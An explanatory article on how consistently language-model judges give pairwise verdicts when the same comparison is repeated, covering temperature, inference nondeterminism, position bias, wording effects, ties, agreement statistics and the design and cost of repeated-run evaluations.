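# Split and unanimous verdicts when a language model judges the same pair of responses repeatedly

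## What it means to ask a model judge the same question repeatedly

A language model judge evaluates the output of a model or a person. Most often, it reads one prompt and two candidate responses, A and B, and names the better one. Developers use model judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. But a judge may name A on one call and B on the next, even when the text is exactly the same. A single call therefore doesn't show whether the judge would give that verdict every time or only a little more than half the time. The simplest way to find out is to repeat the call and count how often the judge names each response.

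*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice of using a language model as a judge its standard form. Others had tried it before, but nobody had studied it systematically. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

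### One pair, ten runs

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot, "Is it safe to leave my slow cooker on while I'm at work?" Response A reads, "Yes. Slow cookers are designed to run for hours unattended. Stand it on a clear, hard surface." Response B reads, "Usually, but no appliance left alone is free of risk. Try it first on a day when you are at home."

The judge receives the question, both responses and an instruction. Under the default instruction in MT-Bench, the judge should choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It should not be swayed by the order of the responses, their length or the assistants' names. The judge then writes a short explanation and ends with a letter that indicates a preference for A, a preference for B or a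 tie.

Each call is a run. Here are two ways ten runs on the slow-cooker pair might come out. The order of the two responses alternates between runs because some judges tend to favour the response in a particular position, first or second, which is known as position bias.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response in first place | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
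| Verdicts, unanimous case | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Verdicts, split case | A | A | B | B | A | A | B | A | A | B |

The judge picks A in every run of the unanimous case, while A wins 6 to 4 in the split case. The first verdict is A in both cases, so a user who stopped after one run could not tell them apart.

### Why the same judge gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how widely it draws. If z_v is the score of token v, then

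p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, T = 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities as they are, higher values flatten them, and values near zero pile nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token. New York University's guide, *Effect of Temperature*, gives a homely illustration. Asked to complete a sentence about the sun shining and the sky, a model at low temperature will almost always answer "blue", while at T = 2 it may come up with a peculiar shade of chartreuse.

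Suppose the slow-cooker verdict were a single token, with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B at T = 1. The formula then gives A a probability of 69% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the model picks A every time. Lowering the temperature can therefore turn a 6 to 4 split into a unanimous verdict without adding any evidence about the two responses. The calculation is less simple for real judges, because they usually write an explanation before the verdict. If an early draw happens to mention B's caution, that may influence everything the model writes afterward.

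Measurements of real judges are consistent with this. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored each of 30 prompt-response items five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of an item's five scores rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The average scores ranked the items in much the same order at all three temperatures, but this is a bit less reassuring because the items were deliberately chosen from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

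Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs and found that one of them still changed its verdict on 7 pairs at T = 0, probably because of rounding and the way the provider batches requests. Many users can no longer set the temperature at all. According to *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the Nette software library, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a temperature value, while Gemini silently ignores it, which is worse because the user believes the setting has taken effect. The restriction may depend on whether the model reasons at length before it answers, since Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report running GPT-5.4 at temperature zero with its reasoning switched off.

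### Verdicts, scores and panels

The slow-cooker judge gave a pairwise verdict, which means it compared two responses. A judge can also read one response alone and give it a pointwise score, such as 8 out of 10. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. For each question, ten models need 10 scores or 45 pairwise comparisons, and twenty models need 20 scores or 190 comparisons. But Zheng and colleagues warn that scores may miss subtle differences between two responses and may shift more when the judge model changes.

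When the two formats give different results, it is mostly because one produces a winner and the other a tie. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench in both formats and each produced a winner, the winner was the same 97% of the time. Counting ties, the results matched 70% of the time. Yagubyan found the same mismatch after repeating each format fifty times. One judge's scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10, and the other's by 0.36, yet the judges kept naming winners, sometimes nearly every time. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 means very little. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so the formats should agree more on pairs with an obvious winner.

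Ten runs of one judge sample the same model ten times, while a panel collects votes from several different models on the same pair. If a judge reliably overrates long answers, more runs will reproduce that error, but the models on a panel may or may not share it. Both designs end in a tally such as 6 to 4, so anyone reporting a vote needs to state which design produced it.

### What the verdicts are for, and what a mistake costs

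Many verdicts are used to rank models. A developer runs several models on the same questions, has a judge compare their responses, and orders the models by how often they win. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over many questions, but they still matter when two models are close. Yagubyan found that on average 13.6% of runs departed from the judge's most common verdict on the pair, and infers that a 100-question benchmark with one run per question would contain about 14 wrong outcomes, enough to reverse some neighbouring ranks. "Wrong" here means only that the run differed from the same judge's majority verdict. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports a compatible result using scores. Over ten repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini, the uncertainty was roughly as large as the typical gap between adjacent models, but small compared with the gap between the best and the worst.

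Other verdicts become training data. A developer records that A beat B and trains a model to produce more responses like A, often through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which response would win. Scattered mistakes in the verdicts make the right preference harder to learn, but if the judge repeats the same mistake across thousands of pairs, the trained model learns the mistaken preference. If the developer records only the winner, a 6 to 4 split also becomes indistinguishable from a 10 to 0 verdict.

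Judges also check whether a response follows a written specification, usually by answering yes or no for each rule, which makes the task similar to a pairwise verdict. How much harm an error does depends on whether it lets a bad response through (a false pass) or blocks a good one (a false fail). Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. The model accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show that nearly every mistake was lenient. How much leniency matters depends on the rules. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes judges that check replies to users who show signs of psychosis, where a false pass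 could leave a harmful reply in circulation.

### Stability, agreement and accuracy

A verdict counts as a mistake only if it disagrees with a reference label, which can be a verified fact, a test result or the majority view of human raters. Zhu built each answer from known parts, so the right labels followed from the construction. MT-Bench has only human preferences as reference labels, and these are an imprecise standard because the human raters agree with each other 81% of the time.

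A judge's stability, agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse. A judge is stable if it gives the same answer when asked the same question again, whether or not that answer matches anyone else's or the reference label. It agrees with a person or another model if they give the same answer, and it is accurate if its answer matches the reference label. When the reference label is the majority human answer, accuracy is the same as agreement with that majority, which is one reason people confuse the two.

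MT-Bench has an example of the difference. A customer buys books worth $280 in total. One response gives the total as $115 and the other as $295. GPT-4 judged the second response correct, adding 100, 90 and 90 to get 295, although it found the right total when asked the question separately. A judge could repeat that verdict a hundred times and it would still be wrong.

A model judge can give consistent scores that agree poorly with human ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored each of 300 responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). It also scored the responses about 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. These are old judges rating the output of a very weak model,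 so the numbers do not carry over to current systems.

Norman and colleagues also found that a judge can be repeatable without being accurate, in a larger study of 21 judges, some of them from 2026. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they measured, but it had one of the three worst results on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness. Stability depends on a judge's settings as well as the model, and Qwen 3 8B's stability was partly due to the temperature of zero. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used a different set-up and found that a Qwen 3 judge gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

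### Correcting for chance

The natural measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two answers match, but it can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs that have reference labels, and each verdict and label is either A or B. Both are A on 75 pairs and both are B on 5, so raw agreement is 80%. On 15 pairs the verdict is A and the label is B, and on the other 5 the verdict is B and the label is A. The verdict is therefore A on 90% of pairs, and the label is A on 80%. If verdicts and labels were assigned independently at random at those rates, they would still be expected to match on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs.

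Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge has covered. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23.

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both parties had said A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which comes to about 0.22 in the original example. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with ordered scales, so it is convenient for measuring one judge's stability, with each run treated as a rater.

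The two judges in Yagubyan's experiment had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 pairs, or 76%, which gives a kappa of 0.51. Kappa can also mislead when the raters' answers barely vary. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes two raters who agreed on 98 of 100 items but had a kappa of 0.00, because one said yes to everything and the other said yes to all but two.

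Raw agreement and kappa also need to cover the same cases. Norman and colleagues report that the best judge on MT-Bench matched the human label 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance explains only part of it, because 85% agreement with their own chance level of one third would give a kappa of about 0.77. Most of the gap probably arises because they left ties out of the agreement figure and apparently included them in kappa.

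### Four explanations of a split

The judge's 6 to 4 split in favour of A could have any of four explanations. The two slow-cooker responses may be about equally good, making the comparison a near-tie. One response may be clearly better, but a defect in the judge, such as a bias towards confident openings, pulls some runs the wrong way. The prompt may be underspecified, so that it is unclear whether the user wants a quick yes or no or a discussion of the risks, and the instruction does not specify how much to value detail. Or the request may be clear enough but involve a value conflict, in which A wins if a direct answer has priority and B wins if caution does.

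Each of these can produce the same 6 to 4 split, so they cannot be told apart from the vote count alone. A user who reads the split as "about equally good" is assuming one explanation without evidence.

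## Choosing what to repeat: sampling, order, wording and judge

Repeated runs can reveal only the effects of what the design varies. Yagubyan defines a trial by its question, its two responses, its prompt template and the judge's settings, which include the model, the temperature and the order of the responses. If all of these stay fixed, ten runs show sampling noise and almost nothing else. Swapping the order exposes position bias, rewording the instruction exposes dependence on wording, and using another model exposes dependence on the judge. If a developer skips one of these changes, the vote may be nearly unanimous only because the same bias affected every run.

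### Identical reruns

The simplest repetition is to send exactly the same text to the same judge again. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. It therefore makes sense to test a judge at the temperature it will run at.

Two settings can make a judge look more stable than it is. If any of the software caches responses, the second run may return a stored copy of the first, which is why Norman and colleagues turned caching off. A fixed random seed can have a similar effect, because every run then makes the same draws.

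### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judging among the practices where people assume that a model gives identical answers at temperature zero. That assumption is often false on a shared server. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines give the clearest explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

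Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1230 when the computer adds from left to right, because rounding removes each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1240. A language model computes many long sums like this for every token.

The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may split up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so two identical requests can produce slightly different token scores. Another common explanation is that the graphics chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines reject this explanation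 for ordinary language model inference, pointing out that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gives exactly the same result every time.

The numerical difference is tiny, and it changes the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, on a different set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise an experiment by Thinking Machines in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

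Anyone who runs a model on their own server can apply this fix, but it makes the model run slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for serving language models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so a developer can run a judge ten times with ten recorded seeds and later reproduce the whole vote. The seed alone is not enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it controls the random draws but not the rounding.

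A developer who reruns the judge ten times at temperature zero learns whether the output is reproducible, but not how close the verdict was, because a judge that only slightly prefers response A will still pick A nearly every time. The developer needs a temperature above zero to see how often the judge picks each response.

### Swapping the order

Suppose two judges each compare the slow-cooker responses 20 times, ten times with A first and ten times with B first. Judge 1 always picks the response that comes first. Judge 2 picks effectively at random.

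| | A first (10 runs) | B first (10 runs) | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A 10, B 0 | A 0, B 10 | A 10, B 10 |
| Judge 2 | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 | A 10, B 10 |

Both judges have the same totals, but judge 1 is unanimous within each order and judge 2 is divided in both. Judge 2's votes are compatible with a near-tie, while judge 1's carry no information about the responses. A developer who looks only at the last column would conclude that both judges find the responses equally good.

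The reverse error is worse. If the developer always puts A first, judge 1 picks A in every run, which looks like the strongest verdict a judge can give. But judge 1 would also pick B in every run if B came first. Repeating the same order a hundred more times would only make the developer more confident in a verdict that comes entirely from position bias.

Real judges are usually less extreme. Suppose a third judge picks A in 9 of 10 runs when A comes first, but in only 5 of 10 when B does. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical model of human and machine judgments, separates preference from position by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A votes to B votes. In slightly simplified notation, let s be the strength of the judge's preference for A and b the advantage of coming first. Then

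log-odds of A when A is first = s + b,
log-odds of A when B is first = s − b.

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives s, and half the difference gives b. The log-odds here are ln(9/1) ≈ 2.2 and ln(5/5) = 0, so s and b are both about 1.1. Without the position bias, this judge would pick A about 75% of the time. With only one order, the developer would have had one equation with two unknowns and couldn't have solved it. The estimate is rough with ten runs per order, and the raw formula fails when a judge is unanimous in either order, because the log-odds are then infinite.

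### Repetition consistency and permutation consistency

*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) gives the two checks separate names. A judge is repetition consistent on a pair in a given order if every run in that order picks the same response. It is permutation consistent if every run in both orders picks the same response. Judge 1 is repetition consistent in both orders but not permutation consistent. A verdict should be called unanimous only if the judge is permutation consistent on that pair.

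The researchers tested three unnamed models, judging each pair 12 times in each order at a temperature of 0.1. One dataset contained pairs of search results, and four contained pairs of chatbot responses with a recorded preference. The judge was repetition consistent in at least one order for 93.7% to 99.3% of pairs. Permutation consistency was much rarer. On the chatbot responses, it held for 24% to 79% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. A developer who used only one order would have seen many unanimous verdicts that did not hold when the order was swapped.

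Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that when the responses are shown in one order, the judge's preference and its position bias favour the same response, so the verdict is unanimous, while in the other order they conflict and the votes split. The data fit this explanation, though the low temperature must also have made unanimity within an order more common.

They also found that the direction of the bias changes from pair to pair. On Emerton-DPO, which has 839 response pairs, one model was permutation consistent on 37% of pairs, leaned towards the first response on 30% and leaned towards the last on 33%. It had almost no position bias on average, yet its verdicts were sensitive to order on up to 63% of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, because the classification assigns a direction to every pair that isn't perfectly consistent, even if the judge was merely noisy. The changing direction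 is still a problem for any method that gives each judge one fixed position bias, as *BayesJudge* does. Swapping the order on every pair is safer.

### One call in each order

The cheapest order swap uses two calls. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a benchmark called SAGE around it. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which makes 19,500 calls, and may declare a tie. Let y_ij be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when it comes first, −1 if it prefers answer j, and 0 for a tie. If the judge is consistent, swapping the order reverses the sign. Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs where this fails:

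IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[y_ij ≠ −y_ji],

where the sum runs over the 15 pairs and 1[…] is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. A verdict that changes from a win to a tie counts as a failure too.

The benchmark has an easy half, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard half, with all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 13 judges were less stable on the hard half, where the answers were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable, with an instability of 0.072 on the easy half and 0.250 on the hard half. Instability rose from 0.143 to 0.436 for GPT-5-Chat and from 0.221 to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 8B. Human graders had an instability of 0.145 on the easy half and 0.332 on the hard half, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so these figures also include ordinary disagreement between graders.

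With one call per order, the measure cannot separate position bias from sampling noise. Leaving ties aside, if a judge picks A with probability p when A is first and with probability q when B is first, the two verdicts conflict with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This probability is 1 for judge 1 and 0.5 for judge 2. An instability of 0.25 could therefore mean that position alone decides a quarter of the pairs, or that the judge chooses at random on half of them. SAGE is a good way to compare judges, but two calls are too few to show why the verdicts on a particular pair conflict.

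### Repeatable and biased

Norman and colleagues both repeated the calls and swapped the order of the responses, with three to five runs per pair at temperature zero. They measured test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha across runs. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the response in a given position, so a bias of 0.19 means a split of roughly 69% to 31%, ignoring ties. The last column in the table below gives the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order. All figures are for MT-Bench.

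| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Position bias | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.935 | 0.041 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that at least one judge would combine a reliability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did. The researchers call this the consistency–bias paradox, but it is not very paradoxical, because a judge that always picked the first response would have perfect test–retest reliability.

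MiniMax M2.7's average position bias is a tenth of Qwen's, yet its verdicts changed with the order of the responses almost as often. Some of these changes are probably noise, since MiniMax is less reliable, and some may come from biases in opposite directions that cancel out in the average, as in the Spotify data. A low average bias is therefore not enough to show that order doesn't affect a judge's verdicts.

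Swapping the order of the responses usually changed verdicts more often on harder questions. On JudgeBench, the average across judges rose from 9.9% to 17.3% of pairs, and Qwen 3 8B reached 36.7%. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. A strong judge can often work out which JudgeBench response is correct, so its stability there may not carry over to pairs in which both responses are acceptable.

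The paper recommends testing a judge with at least three runs at temperature zero and an order swap before deploying it. The swap is more useful than the reruns, because temperature zero suppresses most of the variation that the reruns are meant to reveal.

### Rewording the instruction

A verdict may also depend on how the developer phrases the instruction. A test of this has to change the wording but keep the criterion the same. "Which response is better?" and "Choose the better response" should produce the same votes. "Which response is more careful about safety?" changes the criterion, so B could win the slow-cooker comparison even if the judge made no mistake.

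Feng and colleagues tried several prompts on one small judge, Qwen3-4B, and its SAGE scores barely changed. This is reassuring about the benchmark, but less so about individual verdicts, because SAGE scores measure only how often a judge contradicts itself. A judge could be equally inconsistent under two wordings and still pick different winners. Detecting this would require comparing its votes on the same pair under each wording.

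A more detailed instruction can make the judge's verdicts more consistent. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one grading rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question. This reduced intra-pair instability by 16.1%. They infer that a judge's criteria otherwise vary with the pair of answers it is comparing. Reusing the same rubric in every run avoids the variation that a new rubric each time would add.

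### Changing the judge

Using a second judge model shows whether the verdict depends on which model judges. The second judge needs its own order swap, because position bias varies widely even between models from the same company. Norman and colleagues measured a position bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the developer used only one order, those two models might disagree only because of position bias.

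Votes from different judges belong in separate rows, for the same reason that votes from different orders do. If one judge always picks A and another always picks B, pooling their votes gives an even split, although each judge's own votes are unanimous.

A developer can also change the judge by accident, because providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. It helps to record the exact model version and finish all the runs on a pair within a short period.

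### Whether to allow ties

An instruction can require a winner or let the judge declare a tie. Suppose a judge rates two responses as equal in eight runs out of ten and prefers A once and B once. If the instruction forbids ties, the same judge may well split its votes 5 to 5. A judge that rates A clearly better in half the runs and B clearly better in the other half would produce the same split. *BayesJudge* proves more generally that a given set of forced choices is compatible with any underlying share of ties below 100%.

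However, a judge may rarely use the tie option. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs under an instruction that allowed ties, and apparently only 3.9% of its verdicts were ties. When the judge scored responses one at a time, it used only about 20 different values, so 67% of response pairs received identical scores. With a judge like this, adding a tie option will barely change the spread of votes, and a lack of ties is weak evidence that the responses differ.

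Where the judge does use ties, they can make it look less stable. SAGE, for example, counts a change from A to a tie as an inconsistency. It is still better to allow ties and report all three counts, because nobody can recover ties from forced choices. A result of 5 votes for A, 1 for B and 4 ties is quite different from 7 to 3, and a developer who needs a single winner can discard the ties later.

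### Whether to ask for reasoning first

Reasoning before the verdict could increase or reduce the spread of votes. It could increase the spread because a longer text has more points at which two runs can diverge. Yuan and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition at temperature zero, using 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a similar model that did not reason at length. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. Solving problems is also a different task from judging, but the same mechanism should affect any judge that writes a long explanation.

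The direct evidence on judges points mildly the other way. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's verdicts became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. But when they had several personas of one small model, Qwen3-4B, debate each pair before deciding, instability on the easy half of SAGE rose from 0.129 to 0.334, so more text does not always help. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or minimized it wherever they could, so their figures may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

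A short explanation before the verdict is a reasonable compromise, and the developer can read it later to see what the runs disagreed about. Each run has to generate the whole explanation afresh, because once a judge has written three sentences in favour of A, it will almost certainly choose A. Resampling only the final letter would therefore greatly understate how much the verdict varies.

### A default design and what it costs

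A sensible default is ten runs per pair, five in each order, at the temperature the judge will use in deployment. Every run uses the same instruction, which allows ties and asks for a short explanation before the verdict. The developer counts the verdicts for each order separately before combining them.

Rewording the instruction and changing the judge are worth the expense mainly for pairs whose first ten runs are split. A unanimous verdict can also depend on the wording or the judge, so the developer should check a random sample of the unanimous pairs as well. The table below gives the cost for 500 pairs, assuming that 150 are split and the developer samples 50 of the unanimous ones.

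| Step | Pairs | Calls per pair | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, both orders | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Reworded instruction, both orders | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Second judge, both orders | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| All steps | | | 9,000 |

Applying every step to every pair would take 15,000 calls. On the hard half of SAGE, inputs averaged 1,911 tokens. At that length, 9,000 calls use about 17 million input tokens. At the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, those tokens would cost less than $3 with GPT-4o mini and about $86 with Claude Opus 4.6. A 200-token explanation in each call would add about $45 with Opus.

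A developer who needs only a winner can make fewer calls. Vardasbi and colleagues ran each order once, stopped if one response was ahead, and otherwise repeated both orders until one was. This was as accurate as making 24 calls per pair but took an average of only 3.1 to 9.4, or about 1,600 to 4,700 calls for 500 pairs. But the procedure often stops at 2 to 0, and many of those pairs would have been split after ten runs.

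## Counting the votes: how verdicts distribute and how many runs are needed

The tally from repeated runs on a pair, such as 14 votes for A and 6 for B, is only an estimate of how the judge would vote over a much longer series, and it is a poor estimate with five or ten runs.

### Vote share, margin, flip rate and entropy

Suppose N runs give n_A votes for A, n_B votes for B and n_tie ties. Then

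vote share of A = n_A / N,
margin = |n_A − n_B|,
flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N,
entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the shares p of the three verdicts, and a verdict with no votes adds nothing. Entropy is 0 bits when all runs agree and about 1.58 bits when the three verdicts are equally common.

| Votes for A, for B, ties | Vote share of A | Margin | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
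|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 14, 6, 0 | 0.70 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 9, 8, 3 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.46 |

The vote share and the margin show which response leads, while the flip rate and entropy show only how scattered the votes are. If the last row had 3 votes for B and 8 ties, the flip rate and entropy would stay the same, but A's margin would rise from 1 to 6. Entropy uses all three counts, so it can distinguish tallies with the same flip rate. Tallies of 11, 9, 0 and 11, 5, 4 both have a flip rate of 0.45, but have entropies of 0.99 and 1.44. The margin is hard to interpret without N, because a lead of 8 is substantial in 20 runs but negligible in 2,000.

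Some papers use "flip rate" for a different quantity, the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. With 14 votes to 6, 84 of the 190 pairs disagree, which gives 44% instead of 30%.

### Fifty runs on each of 29 pairs

In Yagubyan's experiment, two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each of the 29 pairs 50 times at a temperature of 1, with ties allowed. GPT-4o-mini wrote one response in each pair and GPT-4o wrote the other. The pairs came from ten categories, including writing, coding, mathematics and ethics.

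The mean flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of pairs with badly split verdicts pulled up the means. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs (28%). According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o-mini never flipped on 8 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini never flipped on 10, but the paper's pair-by-pair tables list 11 and 14. Those tables reproduce the published means and medians, so the higher counts are probably right.

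The highest flip rate was 56%, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning pair. The judge had three options, although Yagubyan describes this rate as worse than a coin flip. Its most common verdict was a tie, with 22 of the 50 votes, and the flip rate doesn't show how the other 28 votes were split between A and B.

Both judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge and roleplay questions. They differed in other categories, such as ethics, where GPT-4o-mini never flipped and GPT-4.1-mini had an average flip rate of 27%. With only two to four pairs in each category, these differences could easily be due to chance.

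The paper's figure for position bias is hard to interpret because the paper uses A both for the response shown first and for the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote. GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict was A on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%), which Yagubyan reads as a preference for the response shown first. If A instead means the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, the 72% might mean that it favours its own writing. This second meaning also fits the unanimous votes better. Both judges voted 50 to 0 for B on one reasoning pair. Each run used a random order, so if the letters meant positions, both judges would have picked whichever response came second all 50 times.

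The experiment is also limited by its single author, small set of pairs, and lack of reference labels. Both judges are small, older models from one provider. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should split less often.

### What happened when the temperature, wording or judge changed

At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one pair, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict still had only half the votes. The smaller number of runs may explain a little of the fall, because a short series tends to understate the flip rate. Chance usually puts one response ahead, so a judge that picks A or B at random has an expected flip rate of 38% over ten runs and 44% over fifty.

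Yagubyan also tried a second wording of the instruction on ten pairs, with 20 runs per judge under each wording. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, and the flip rate moved by an average of 13.4 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the effect of wording alone, because the second instruction also told the judge to think step by step, and because two sets of 20 runs can produce different majorities even under the same wording. If the judge's true vote share is 0.55, the majorities differ about 44% of the time, counting a tie as a coin toss.

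Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this kind of inflation directly. They gave a judge identical instructions under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per label in each order, the usual calculation still produced an effect of 0.041. In general, the expected excess is

(K − 1) / (2KR) × (chance that two identical calls disagree),

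where K is the number of wordings and R is the number of calls for each wording in each order. Doubling the calls halves the excess. After the researchers corrected for it, the estimate fell to −0.005, which is close to the right answer.

More worryingly, the same paper reports that lowering the temperature increased the effect of wording. When Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 pairs with 48 wordings, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical calls disagreed from 35% to 0.6%, but raised the corrected wording effect from 0.011 to 0.054. This effect measures how far the votes under each wording lie from the overall average. The rise was smaller for Gemma4-31B.

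Suppose one wording of the judging prompt gives response A 55% of the votes at temperature 1 and another gives it 45%. At temperature 0, the judge picks A nearly every time with the first wording and B nearly every time with the second. A developer who lowers the temperature to get unanimous votes may therefore get a verdict that depends mostly on the prompt's wording.

Changing the judge also changed some majority verdicts. In three of the seven pairs on which the two judges disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie. On one hard pair, GPT-4o-mini picked A in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini picked B in 45. Running either judge more times would not resolve that disagreement.

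### Small score gaps and clear winners

When Yagubyan's two judges scored the responses separately, neither gave A and B significantly different scores overall. Yagubyan concludes from this and the small score gaps within pairs that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when the responses are equally good.

The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The instruction allowed ties, so the judges did not have to choose. The significance test checked whether A scored higher than B across all the pairs, and it could easily find no significant difference for a judge that preferred A on half the pairs and B on the rest. The gaps within pairs are also less negligible than they look. A response's score typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. GPT-4.1-mini's average gap of 0.36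 is three times that. The judge may have had a slight but real preference that a direct comparison brings out.

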